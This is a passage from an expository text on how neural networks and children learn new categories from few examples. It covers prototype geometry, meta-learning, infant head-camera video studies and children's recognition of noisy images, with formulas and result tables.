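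Suppose a network has only two features, the first responding to ringed tails and the second to striped backs. A learner must use them to distinguish coatis, which have ringed tails, from numbats, which have striped backs. Two coati pictures give the points (4, 0) and (6, 4). The second picture scores high on stripes because branches cast shadows across the animal's back. Two numbat pictures give (1, 4) and (1, 6). The averages are (5, 2) for coatis and (1, 5) for numbats.

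A third coati, also in the shade, comes out at (4, 4). Its distance from the coati average is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx 2.2$ and its distance from the numbat average is $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx 3.2$, so the rule correctly calls it a coati. With only the first picture of each animal, the distances would have been 4 from the coati and 3 from the numbat, and the rule would have called it a numbat. The first coati was not typical, and averaging it with another compensated for that.

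Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested the rule with ResNet-50 on 1,000 categories it had not been trained on. They compared two categories at a time, so guessing would be right half the time. The rule was right 98.6% of the time with five pictures of each category and 92.0% with one. With features from an untrained network, or with raw pixels, accuracy was only about 50 to 65%. Almost all of the ability to learn from so few pictures therefore came from the earlier training.

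These accuracies are for choosing between two categories, and most pairs drawn from 1,000 categories are easy to tell apart, such as a gull and a pizza. A test like Omniglot is harder because with 20 categories to choose from, the correct average has to be nearer to the new picture than each of 19 others. If the rule were right in each comparison 92% of the time and the errors were independent, it would be right in all 19 only about 21% of the time. With five pictures, the same calculation gives about 77%. These estimates are rough because the errors are probably not independent, but they show why 92% from one example is a modest achievement. Sorscher and colleagues mention studies in which people classified new categories with 90 to 95% accuracy after a few exposures, but the tasks were different.

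The earlier training doesn't need category labels, since networks trained on unlabelled pictures, or on pictures paired with text, also did well on new categories. ResNet-50 improved steadily as it was trained on more categories. A 2024 review, *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, compares a pretrained network with the visual system of a mature animal and describes few-shot learning as building on earlier learning about many other categories.

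The rule can also work without a picture. Sorscher and colleagues used a separate program that represents each English word by a list of numbers, based on which words occur near it in text. They rotated, shifted and scaled these lists so that the names of the 1,000 familiar categories lined up with the averages for their pictures. When they did the same to the names of new categories and used the results in place of averages, accuracy was 93.4%, slightly better than with one picture. This is like learning what a pangolin is by hearing that it is an anteater with scales, which also depends on earlier experience. *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples in Computational Models* makes the related proposal that learners can describe a new category by its resemblance to whole familiar categories as well as by simpler visual features.

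Earlier training on photographs helps less when the new category depends on something a network rarely needs to notice in photographs. *Geoclidean* (2022) used 37 categories defined by rules of ruler-and-compass construction, as in Euclid. For each category, thirty people saw five examples and then judged whether 15 new figures belonged, including some that broke the rule only slightly. People generalised well, but the leading pretrained vision models of the time did badly. Networks trained since 2022 may do better, but the result suggests that people brought something to the task that the tested networks had not learned from photographs.

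### Why a few examples can be enough

Photographs of one category form a cloud of points in feature space. (A *perceptual manifold*, which matters for adversarial examples, is instead the set of all inputs that an observer confidently assigns to one category.) Sorscher and colleagues worked out how the shapes and positions of two clouds determine the error of the nearest-average rule.

Suppose the centres of clouds $a$ and $b$ are a distance $d$ apart, and the average squared distance of a cloud's points from its centre is $R_a^2$ for $a$ and $R_b^2$ for $b$. The learner has one example of each category and sees a test picture from $a$. The test picture and the example of $a$ lie in unrelated directions from the centre of $a$, so the squared distance between them averages $R_a^2+R_a^2$. The squared distance from the test picture to the example of $b$ averages $d^2+R_a^2+R_b^2$. On average,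 then, the test picture is closer to its own category by

$$d^2+R_b^2-R_a^2.$$

With $m$ examples of each category, averaging divides the examples' own contribution to these distances by $m$, and the advantage becomes $d^2+(R_b^2-R_a^2)/m$. Sorscher and colleagues divide this by $R_a^2$, take half of it, and compare it with how much it varies from one set of pictures to another. The result is the signal-to-noise ratio,

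$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac{1}{2}\;\frac{\|\Delta x_0\|^2+\left(R_b^2/R_a^2-1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m}+\dfrac{\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\|^2}{m}+\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2}},$$

where $\|\Delta x_0\|^2=d^2/R_a^2$. The error rate is the area under a normal curve beyond this many standard deviations, so a ratio of 1 gives 16% errors and a ratio of 2 gives 2.3%.

The formula contains four properties of the clouds. Greater *distance* between the centres, compared with the size of the cloud, reduces errors.

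When two categories differ in *radius*, the rule favours the tighter one. A single example of a varied category is likely to lie far from most other members, so the rule often assigns them to the other category. In a test with two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the one-shot rule correctly classified 87% of the gentian pictures but only 44% of the plumbago pictures, which is worse than guessing. This bias shrinks as $m$ grows.

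*Dimension*, written $D_a$, is the number of independent directions in which a category's pictures vary substantially. If $R_i$ is the extent of the cloud in direction $i$, then

$$D_a=\frac{\left(\sum_i R_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i R_i^4},$$

which equals $k$ for a cloud that varies equally in $k$ directions and not at all in others. High dimension helps, which may seem odd, since it means that the pictures vary in more ways. The reason is that two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. An untypical example is then unlikely to be untypical in the same way as a test picture, or in the opposite way, so its oddity has little effect on which average is nearest.

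Sorscher and colleagues estimated a dimension of about 35 for ResNet-50's features and about 12 for the monkey brain area described below. For two clouds of equal size with $\|\Delta x_0\|^2=0.5$, ignoring overlap, the error rate with one example is 19% at dimension 12 and 7% at dimension 35. With five examples, the error rates fall to about 2.6% and 0.05%.

*Overlap* is how much a category varies along the line between the two centres. The terms $\Delta x_0\cdot U_a$ and $\Delta x_0\cdot U_b$ measure it for the two clouds. Overlap is the only source of error that more examples can't remove, because the last term under the square root doesn't contain $m$. To do better, a learner has to use the clouds' shapes as well as their centres, but Sorscher and colleagues found that such a rule had no real advantage until there were more than about eight examples.

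The theory also bears on a long dispute in psychology over whether people compare a new object with the average of a category (a *prototype*) or with individual remembered examples. Experiments with simple artificial stimuli tended to favour remembered examples. Sorscher and colleagues found that comparing with remembered examples works better when a category has few dimensions and the learner has many examples, and that comparing with the average works better when there are many dimensions and few examples, as with photographs.

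### How networks differ from visual cortex

The formula accurately predicted ResNet-50's errors on pairs of new categories. Sorscher and colleagues also applied it to recordings from macaque monkeys that had looked at 64 computer-generated objects. The features were the firing rates of 168 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. With five examples, the nearest-average rule was right 84% of the time, compared with 80% for AlexNet's features and 93% for ResNet-50's on the same objects. With recordings from V4, an earlier stage, it was right 69% of the time. The monkeys themselves didn't learn the categories, so the experiment shows only that their visual cortex contains enough information for a simple rule to classify objects from a few examples.

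Networks and cortex reached similar accuracy in different ways. In the networks, the dimension of the clouds rose sharply in the early layers and fell in the later ones. In the monkeys, it fell between the first stage of visual cortex and V4, then rose again in the inferotemporal cortex. Dimension was therefore lowest in V4, even though the network layer that best predicts V4's activity has the network's highest dimension. Wider separation between the categories in V4 compensated for the low dimension.

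St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, analysed brain scans of eight volunteers who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They found that some areas of visual cortex supported more accurate few-shot classification than others, mainly because those areas separated the centres of categories more widely. In the early and middle layers of networks, by contrast, accuracy improved because dimension increased. Most of the analysis used brain activity predicted by another network, which they had trained on the scans to remove noise, so that network may have affected some of the details. They confirmed that the formula also held for the measured activity.

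In both brains and networks, dimension tended to fall where separation rose, so a system can't easily maximise both. This matters for the argument that the same good biases make people both quick to learn and robust. Sorscher and colleagues note that earlier work had linked low-dimensional clouds to robustness and to the capacity to store more familiar categories, whereas in their own theory, high-dimensional clouds are better for learning from a few examples. A change that makes a network learn faster could therefore make it less robust, though none of these studies tested for that directly.

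### Teaching a network a prior

Ordinary training teaches a network one task. In *meta-learning*, a program trains the network on many small tasks, each with its own few examples, so that it becomes better at learning new tasks of the same kind. The prototypical network on Omniglot learned like this, from many thousands of one-shot puzzles. A widely used method called MAML looks for starting weights $\theta$ that minimise

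$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big).$$

For each of the $N$ tasks, the program begins with the starting weights $\theta$, takes a training step of size $\alpha$ on some of the task's examples, and measures the loss on other examples from that task. It then changes $\theta$ so that the same step would give a lower loss on those other examples. The final $\theta$ gives the network an inductive bias suited to tasks of that kind.

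Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used MAML to transfer a prior from a Bayesian model to a neural network. The Bayesian model assumes that concepts are logical formulas such as "green or triangle", and that short formulas are more likely than long ones. Marinescu and colleagues drew 10,000 concepts from this model and turned each into a small task, in which the network saw up to 20 labelled objects and had to classify all 16 possible ones. They deliberately made some of the labels wrong so that the network would learn to tolerate exceptions.

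The trained network classified objects similarly to people in an earlier experiment. Those people learned to sort nine objects, each with four yes-or-no features, into categories A and B, and then classified all 16 possible objects. No simple rule fits all nine, but sorting by the first feature alone gets seven right. People put one new object in category A 82% of the time, and the network gave an 84% probability that it belonged there. For another, the figures were 20% and 19%. Across all 16 objects, the network's answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers.

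A network of the same design without the meta-learning accounted for none of it, but the comparison favors meta-learning. After the single pass through the examples it was allowed, the ordinary network gave every object a probability of 52%, including the nine it had just trained on, so it had barely learned anything. With more passes it would probably have learned the nine, though perhaps not in the way people do. The objects were also strings of four digits, so the task didn't require finding the relevant features in a picture.

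The result weakens the argument's contrast between inductive bias and experience, because the two networks had the same architecture and the one with the human-like bias got it from training. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), meta-learning has allowed ordinary networks to make several kinds of generalisation that researchers had taken as evidence for built-in symbols. But the bias in Marinescu and colleagues' network still came from people, who wrote down the prior and generated 10,000 tasks from it. Marinescu and colleagues don't claim that people acquire their own biases this way.

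Meta-learning without such a prior can also need a lot of background experience. On Omniglot, the prototypical network's error rate more than doubled, to 30.1%, when it had only five alphabets to learn from.

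## What infants see, and what networks learn from it

A child who is awake half the time has spent more than 4,000 hours looking at things by her first birthday. She may learn new names quickly because of that experience rather than an inborn bias. To find out, researchers put small cameras on infants' heads to record *egocentric video*, which approximates what the infants see. They study the recordings, and also train networks on them and test what the networks learn.

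If a network with few built-in assumptions learned as much from such video as a child does, that would undermine the second step of the argument, that inductive bias makes the difference. So far, networks trained on the video recognise many things in the home of the child who wore the camera, but do poorly with pictures taken elsewhere. This may be because they lack a child's biases, or because the recordings leave out most of what the child experiences.

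### A few objects, seen many times

Researchers usually train networks on pictures of many different objects in each category, because variety tends to improve generalisation. An infant at home, however, sees the same few cups again and again.

Ramirez and colleagues measured this repetition. Fourteen infants aged 7 to 11 months wore a 22-gram camera on a headband at home, with no experimenter present. The researchers chose 87 mealtimes, averaging 11 minutes each, because infants learn the names of many mealtime objects early. They took one image every five seconds, and coders identified each individual object, or *instance*, in eight categories: bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window.

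On average, one instance, such as a particular cup, accounted for 48% of an infant's views of a category. The three most frequent instances accounted for 78%, so Mervis's son, with his three ducks, was not unusual. Tables were the most repetitive category, with 75% of views showing the same table, and chairs were the least, with 29%.

Two views of the same cup can differ more than views of two different cups. To compare two images, Ramirez and colleagues counted the pixels in each of 512 ranges of colour and correlated the counts. They used whole images because infants don't see objects already marked off from their surroundings. Pairs of images of an infant's most frequent object were more alike, on average, than other pairs from the same category, but many of these pairs were very different. A cup looks different when it is upside down, half hidden, in the dishwasher or tinted purple by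 a nearby screen.

The researchers then drew a map for each infant and category, with a line between any two images whose similarity was in the top 10%. The images formed dense clusters of similar views with fewer lines between clusters, a pattern Ramirez and colleagues call "lumpy". Only 20% of the images had no line to any other. That figure rose to 50% when the researchers shuffled the infant and category labels, and to 43% when they shuffled half-minute blocks, which kept neighbouring images together. The similarity of images taken seconds apart therefore doesn't fully explain the lines. But the shuffling also mixed images from different homes, so part of the pattern may come from each infant's surroundings staying the same.

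The researchers hypothesise that this mixture helps infants generalise. Similar views let a learner connect one image of a cup to the next, and very different views show how much the cup's appearance can vary. A learner who knows how one sippy cup varies in appearance may then know something about how other cups do.

They tested the idea on networks using two kinds of picture. For each kind, they made a "lumpy" training set, in which one instance appeared much more often than the others, and a "uniform" set of the same size.

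| | Computer-generated objects | Photographs of animal faces |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Airplane, bed, bottle, car, chair, camera | Dog, cat, pig, Java sparrow, chimpanzee, ferret |
| Training pictures per category | About 600 | 250 |
| Lumpy set | 35% show one object, the rest show five others | Many show one animal, including mirror images; about 190 animals in all |
| Uniform set | Six objects, equally often | 250 animals, one picture each |
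| Test pictures per category | 300 of each of two new objects | 250 of new animals |

Three networks started from random weights and learned from these pictures with correct category labels: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and TinyViT, a small network of a different design. They classified the training pictures almost perfectly. On new objects and animals, all three did better after lumpy training than after uniform training, with both kinds of picture, by an average of 3.8, apparently in percentage points. ResNet-50 classified 57% of the new computer-generated pictures correctly after uniform training, compared with 17% for guessing.

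The less varied set has a small advantage, but even a tie would have been informative, since researchers generally expect the more varied set to do better. A child who sees the same cup every day may not be at a disadvantage.

However, the experiment doesn't show that a few examples are enough. ResNet-50 went through 3,600 computer-generated pictures 50 times, with a correct label at each of the 180,000 presentations. The cause of the difference is also unclear. The lumpy set of animal faces was lumpier by only one of four measures of similarity, and it contained mirror images, which programmers often add to training data because they improve generalisation. Ramirez and colleagues say the next step is to control which examples infants see and test how they generalise.

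### Category structure at two months

Infants may already have groupings of objects to build on when they start to learn names. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of awake infants as they looked at pictures of three examples from each of 12 categories, such as cats, birds, trees, towels and shopping carts. They obtained usable scans from 101 infants of about two months and 44 of about nine months, and compared them with scans of 17 adults.

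For each pair of the 36 pictures, the researchers correlated the patterns of activity that the two pictures produced in a given brain area. They compared the resulting table of similarities with an idealised table in which pictures from the same category are alike and pictures from different categories differ.

In the ventral visual cortex, an area important for recognition in adults, pictures from the same category already produced similar patterns at two months, even after the researchers corrected for the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness. The area also distinguished animate from inanimate things, and this distinction became much clearer with age, as the correlation with the idealised table for animacy rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Experiments that measure where infants look had not found this distinction in infants younger than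 ten months.

Another area, on the side of the brain, showed no such structure at two or nine months, although adults use it to recognise objects. Visual information normally reaches this area before the later parts of the ventral cortex. O’Doherty and colleagues conclude that the infant brain does not develop categories in the order it processes an image, from simple features to complex ones.

O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants with the network AlexNet. Trained versions of AlexNet matched the infants' brain activity better than an untrained one, even when the training used no category labels. The infants' brains therefore responded to features of a kind that a learner can acquire from images alone, though the infants may not have acquired them that way. A two-month-old has blurry eyesight and limited colour vision, and the researchers doubt that experience explains all the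 structure they found. They suggest that infants may be born with a rough ability to distinguish categories, which experience then refines.

The signal was very weak. At two months, the average correlations between pairs of pictures in the ventral cortex ranged from about −0.008 to 0.008, so the result describes the group rather than individual infants. Pictures from one category may also share visual features other than the four the researchers corrected for.

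If the result holds, an infant who learns the word "cat" at eight months can, like a pretrained network, attach it to a grouping that her visual system already makes, at least roughly. She doesn't have to form the category from the few cats that people name for her. This would explain how infants can learn names quickly even if the groupings take longer to develop. But an infant whose brain responds differently to cats and birds may not be able to use that difference, and the scans don't show whether evolution or two months of looking produced it.

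### What a network learned from one child

Training a network on video recorded from a child's point of view is a more direct way to find out what experience can teach. Most such studies use SAYCam, for which three children, known as S, A and Y, wore head cameras for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It has 221 hours of video from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) used the video without the sound to study how a network might learn to see.

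Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, added speech to the video. They used 61 hours of recordings made when S was between 6 and 25 months old, which yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, such as "You want to pour that in the bucket?" They did not label which object a word referred to, or build in the assumption that words refer to objects.

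The system consists of two networks. One turns a frame into a list of numbers, $v$, and the other turns an utterance into a list of the same length, $u$. The vision network learned beforehand from the child's video alone, without words. A program then adjusted the system so that frames and utterances from the same moment got similar lists, and those from different moments got dissimilar ones. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, give the penalty for matching $N$ frames to $N$ utterances as

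$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)},$$

where $v_i\cdot u_j$ measures how similar frame $i$ is to utterance $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.07. They average this with a second penalty for matching utterances to frames.

Suppose there are only two pairs, and a frame of a ball has a similarity of 0.3 to its own utterance and 0.1 to the other. The fraction is then about 0.95 and the frame's penalty is 0.06. If the two similarities were equal, the fraction would be 0.5 and the penalty 0.69.

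An utterance may mention a ball that is out of view, or a ball that is only one of ten things in view. But the word "ball" occurs with balls more often than with any particular carpet or chair, so over many moments the program moves the word's numbers towards those for balls. Psychologists call this *cross-situational learning*, and some think children learn their first words this way.

To test the system, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, and it chose the picture most similar to the word. One set of pictures came from S's recordings and covered 22 categories. The other showed single objects from 64 categories on a white background, like the pictures psychologists show infants. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

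| System | Frames from the child's recordings | Objects on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances shuffled among frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple classifier trained on labelled pictures like those in the test | 81.6% | 90.7% |
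| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The system needed matching speech to learn. When the researchers shuffled the utterances, it did little better than guessing. On the child's own scenes, it performed nearly as well as CLIP, which learned from far more data. Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that current models "don't need as much input as they're getting".

The second column supports him less well. CLIP made almost no mistakes with objects on a white background, while the system trained on the child's recordings was only about ten percentage points above chance. CLIP had an advantage because it had trained on pictures of this kind and the other system hadn't. But infants haven't either, and they still know several words when psychologists test them with such pictures.

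The simple classifier used the vision network's features, as the nearest-average rule in the previous section did, but learned from labelled pictures instead of overheard speech. It got 90.7% right on the isolated objects. The features learned from the child's video were therefore good enough to distinguish most of these objects, which suggests that the system's main difficulty was linking them to words. Vong and colleagues estimate that one direct label was worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

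For example, the adults in S's recordings said "hand" mainly while he was playing with sand, so the system came to associate both "hand" and "sand" with sand. Many psychologists think children expect different words to have different meanings. A child with this bias who already knew "sand" would have a reason to look for another meaning for "hand".

Vong and colleagues claim only that a learner can make real progress on first words without strong biases of this sort, and the control experiments support that claim. They don't rule out that children have such biases, and they note that training might produce some of them.

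### More children and more video

To check whether the result depended on something unusual about one child's recordings, Vong and Lake used software to transcribe all three children's videos, about 500 hours in total, and trained separate systems on each child's recordings. They tested each system on frames from the same child's videos that it had not trained on. The test covered 41 categories, and the system chose from four pictures each time. The best systems got 51% right for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A.

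The systems also recognised things in the other children's videos, though less accurately. On pictures of objects against a white background, accuracy was 36 to 37% for S, 30% for A and 28% for Y. The systems therefore learned some words from a single child's recordings, and had difficulty with other kinds of picture, for all three children. The children are not a random sample, however, since each had a psychologist as primary caregiver.

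Vong and Lake suspect that the systems' accuracy depends on how often people talked about what the child could see. In A's videos, the parents often discussed things unrelated to the scene. As a rough measure, they used CLIP to count the frames that closely matched the utterances paired with them. S's recordings had 9,320 such frames, Y's had 3,514 and A's had 3,223. The systems' accuracy ranked the children in the same order, but this is weak evidence because there were only three children.

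More video from the same child raised accuracy only a little. On the original test with 22 categories, a system trained on software transcripts of the original videos got 56.9% right. With transcripts of all S's videos, about 3.5 times as much data, accuracy rose to 63.2%. These figures may be a poor guide to how much video a network needs to match a child. CLIP scored only 66.7% on this test, partly because words like "floor" and "hand" could apply to several of the pictures. A system near that score might have little room to improve, even if it were learning a great deal from more video.

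In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) used 863 hours of video from BabyView, a newer collection recorded by 31 children. To find out how much it matters whether the words describe what is in view, they also trained on adults' egocentric video, instructional videos and captioned photographs, with similar numbers of images and utterances from each source.

To measure this, they had a CLIP network score the similarity between each image and its own utterance, and then between each image and a randomly chosen utterance. If $P$ is the distribution of the first set of scores and $Q$ the distribution of the second, the alignment of the data is

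$$\mathcal{A}=\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An alignment near 0 means that the real pairs look no better matched than random ones.

They trained two kinds of system on each source. One learned to match images with utterances, much like Vong and colleagues' system, and the other learned to produce the words that go with an image. The test had about 3,700 two-choice questions on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, and used words from each system's own training data.

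| Training data | Alignment | Matching system | Word-producing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's video | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' egocentric video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Guessing | | 50% | 50% |

The systems trained on children's video showed almost no learning on this test. They may have done worse than the earlier system trained on S's video because the tests were very different. The 22-category test used common things from S's own surroundings, while Lin and colleagues included rare words and used pictures from outside the recordings. S's system had also done poorly with outside pictures. Another possible reason is that BabyView spreads its video over 31 children, an average of 28 hours each. The pooled video may therefore contain less of the repetition of individual cups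 and spoons that Ramirez and colleagues found in infants' experience.

The captions clearly cause some of the learning. To check that alignment matters, Lin and colleagues shuffled captions among the photographs. The matching system's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.9% with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three quarters, and the level of guessing with all of them.

Poor alignment may not be the whole explanation. With three quarters of the captions shuffled, the system still did much better than the one trained on children's video. The children's video may be even less well aligned, but the photographs also frame their subjects clearly, while a head camera records things that are half out of view or blurred by movement. The shuffling experiment left the photographs unchanged, so it can't show how much this matters.

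Many theories of development hold that hearing names helps children see categories. In these networks, learning to connect images with words did little to improve visual recognition and often made it worse. This fits the finding that much of the structure in infants' visual cortex is present before they understand names, but the result may only reflect how the networks were trained.

Lin and colleagues have turned the problem into a public challenge. Entrants may train only on the BabyView recordings and must come closer to the performance of systems trained on web data. If someone succeeds, it will show that the main thing missing was better learning methods rather than more data. The researchers suggest several directions, such as linking speech to things seen a moment earlier, following gaze and pointing, and connecting words with actions.

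In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) built a bias towards treating the scene as a set of objects into a system trained on S's recordings, to help it work out when and where the named thing is in view. It was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than Vong and colleagues' system on a 15-category version of the original test, and it also did better on other kinds of picture. So the bias helps, but a gain of this size doesn't suggest that it was the main thing the earlier system lacked.

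### What the cameras leave out

When a network learns something from a child's recordings, this shows that a learner with that network's biases can learn it from that kind of data. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network gets much less information than the child did. The 61 hours of recordings from S cover about 1% of the time he was awake over those months, and Vong and colleagues' system treated the footage as separate still images. S saw continuous motion, so he could watch a ball roll behind a chair and come out the other side.

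A head camera also doesn't record where the child is looking. According to Ramirez and colleagues, 80% of infants' and children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the image, but a kitchen scene can have several objects in that area. When a parent follows a child's gaze and names the cup the child is looking at, the child gets information that a network can't recover from the frame and the words alone.

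The child can also pick the cup up. She feels its shape, turns it to see the other side, and finds out that it holds milk. Her two eyes help her judge how far away it is and separate it from the table behind, while a camera with one lens gives only a flat image. Either touch or two-eyed vision could teach her to treat a cup as a solid object with a stable shape. A network trained on video without that information would then seem to lack a bias towards objects.

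The network has some advantages too. It can go through the same recordings dozens of times, while the child experiences each moment once, though she may remember it. Its transcript is already divided into words, which she has to find in a stream of sound. The camera also records a sharper picture than a young infant sees, although Lu and colleagues suggest that early blur may help a learner.

Even a network's success doesn't completely separate the effects of experience from those of inborn bias, because the child helped to make the recording. He turned towards some things, ignored others, and carried his favourite objects around. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their system benefited from the child's attention and actions. If S brought balls close to his face because of an inborn interest in small, movable objects, the video contains large, clear views of balls because of that interest.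 A network can learn "ball" from the video without having the interest, but a learner without it might never have recorded such a video.

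## How early children recognise distorted objects, and how much they had seen

Adults can recognise objects in noisy photographs that networks trained on ImageNet misclassify. Perhaps this is because they have spent decades looking at things, often in fog, at dusk or through dirty windows. If so, young children should struggle to recognise objects in distorted pictures and improve with age. If robustness depends more on how people learn, or on what they are born with, children may already be robust at an early age.

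Huber and colleagues tested these predictions on 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, then estimated how many images people of each age had seen. Children of about five already recognised objects in noisy pictures far better than networks trained on ImageNet. They had also seen many fewer images than the most robust networks, though the size of the difference depends on what counts as an image.

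### Noisy and smeared photographs

In each trial, a child saw a photograph for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of random noise called a *mask*. The child then pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet, each standing for a category such as knife, bear or clock. The child could take as long as needed, and could stop after any block of 20 pictures. To keep the children interested, the researchers made the test part of a game about training a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide.

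In one experiment, with 48 children and three adults, the researchers added salt-and-pepper noise to grey photographs by turning 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels black or white. In another, with 46 children and three adults, a program smeared the photographs by shifting small parts of them, at four strengths including zero. The other participants saw pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and at every age they mostly relied on shape.

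Huber and colleagues tested five networks on the same photographs. VGG-19 and ResNeXt had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, BiT-M on 14 million, SWSL on 940 million and SWAG on 3.6 billion. The researchers included VGG-19 because it is simple and well known. Each of the others was the most robust network of its general design for its dataset size, according to an existing set of tests.

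The table gives the percentage of correct answers, leaving out the mildest distortions. Guessing would give about 6%.

| | No noise | 20% noise | 35% noise | No smear | Medium smear | Strong smear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 71 | 58 | 31 | 77 | 55 | 29 |
| Ages 7–9 | 91 | 66 | 45 | 91 | 70 | 43 |
| Ages 10–12 | 93 | 66 | 46 | 94 | 71 | 45 |
| Ages 13–15 | 94 | 73 | 51 | 96 | 79 | 53 |
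| Adults | 96 | 72 | 53 | 99 | 88 | 55 |
| VGG-19 | 98 | 6 | 8 | 96 | 30 | 10 |
| ResNeXt | 99 | 29 | 8 | 99 | 50 | 26 |
| BiT-M | 99 | 79 | 59 | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| SWSL | 100 | 71 | 48 | 100 | 61 | 18 |
| SWAG | 100 | 96 | 76 | 100 | 69 | 23 |

The youngest children were less accurate than adults even without distortion, so the figures can be compared in two ways. *Absolute accuracy* is the percentage of correct answers. *Normalised accuracy* is that percentage divided by the same observer's accuracy on undistorted pictures. Both can mislead. Absolute accuracy makes a child seem less robust if she doesn't recognise clocks even in clear pictures. Someone who always guessed would have perfect normalised accuracy, because distortion can't make guessing any worse.

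The youngest children lost about as many percentage points of accuracy to distortion as adults did. The heaviest noise lowered the children's accuracy by 40 points and the adults' by 43, while strong smearing lowered the children's by 48 and the adults' by 44. But the children started lower, so they kept a smaller share of their accuracy: 43% under the heaviest noise and 38% under strong smearing, compared with 55% for adults in both cases. With 20% noise, however, they kept a slightly larger share than adults. ResNeXt kept only 8% of its accuracy under the heaviest noise.

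Huber and colleagues conclude that four- to six-year-olds are already as robust as adults, or nearly so. They attribute the children's lower overall accuracy to particular categories. The youngest recognised aeroplanes almost as well as adults, but got 36% of the undistorted clocks right, compared with 97% for adults. On this account, children learn more categories as they grow up but don't change how they recognise the ones they already know.

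This can't be the whole explanation. If the youngest children had lost the same share of their accuracy as adults, they would have got 39% right under the heaviest noise and 43% under strong smearing, but they got 31% and 29%. Some ability to handle severe distortion therefore seems to develop after the age of six.

That would fit better with *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, which cites evidence that children don't recognise objects in clutter, noise or unusual lighting as well as adults until they are at least ten. Huber and colleagues' adult figures are also imprecise, because only three adults saw each distortion. But under noise, the difference between the five-year-olds and ResNeXt is larger than any reasonable margin of error. Under smearing, the two had similar absolute accuracy, and the children's advantage appears only after normalisation.

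Noise covers parts of an object's outline, while an unusual pose, such as a chair tipped on its back, changes the outline itself. According to *Perceptual reorganization*, infants recognise simple shapes in different orientations soon after birth, but children take at least ten years to match adults at recognising familiar objects in unusual orientations. Early skill with noisy pictures therefore doesn't guarantee early skill with unusual poses, and the same may be true of networks.

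### Why the pictures appear so briefly

Showing pictures only briefly makes the comparison between people and networks fairer. Most image classifiers pass signals in one direction, from the first layer to the last. The brain also sends signals back from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones, which is called *recurrent processing*. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* used displays of 50 and 200 milliseconds because processing in people is probably still mostly one-way at 200 milliseconds. A mask reduces the processing that continues after the picture has gone.

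*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* compared people's accuracy with and without masks on images altered in 17 ways. Masks clearly reduced accuracy for the eight hardest alterations but not for the nine easiest, so people's robustness to severe distortion probably depends partly on recurrent processing, which the usual networks don't have. Huber and colleagues showed their images for 300 milliseconds, which may have given participants time for some recurrent processing.

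The short display probably didn't cause the youngest children's lower accuracy. In *How much can children see and report about their experience*, children aged five and six may have perceived natural scenes shown for 267 milliseconds as well as adults did, but they seemed to find the task harder at 133 milliseconds.

### Counting what a child has seen

Researchers know how many images they trained a network on, but they have to estimate how many a child has seen. Huber and colleagues counted *fixations*, the brief periods when the eyes stay nearly still and take in most of their information.

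A child who is awake 12 hours a day for five years is awake for about 79 million seconds. When children of this age look at pictures, each fixation lasts about 390 milliseconds. At that rate, a child makes 2.56 fixations a second, or about 200 million in five years. Huber and colleagues estimate 254 million for their youngest group, which works out at almost 15 waking hours a day. That seems too high for children who were awake for 11.5 hours a day in their first year, but the choice of what to count affects the estimate much more.

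A child eating breakfast may look at the same bowl a hundred times, and it isn't obvious whether to count that as a hundred images or one. Huber and colleagues therefore made four estimates of the number of images seen, counting a new image at every fixation, every second, every eight seconds or every minute. The last column of the table divides the number of images shown to SWAG in training by the estimate for the teenagers.

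| A new image every | Ages 4–6 | Ages 13–15 | SWAG compared with ages 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | 254 million | 779 million | 9 times as many |
| Second | 85 million | 259 million | 28 times as many |
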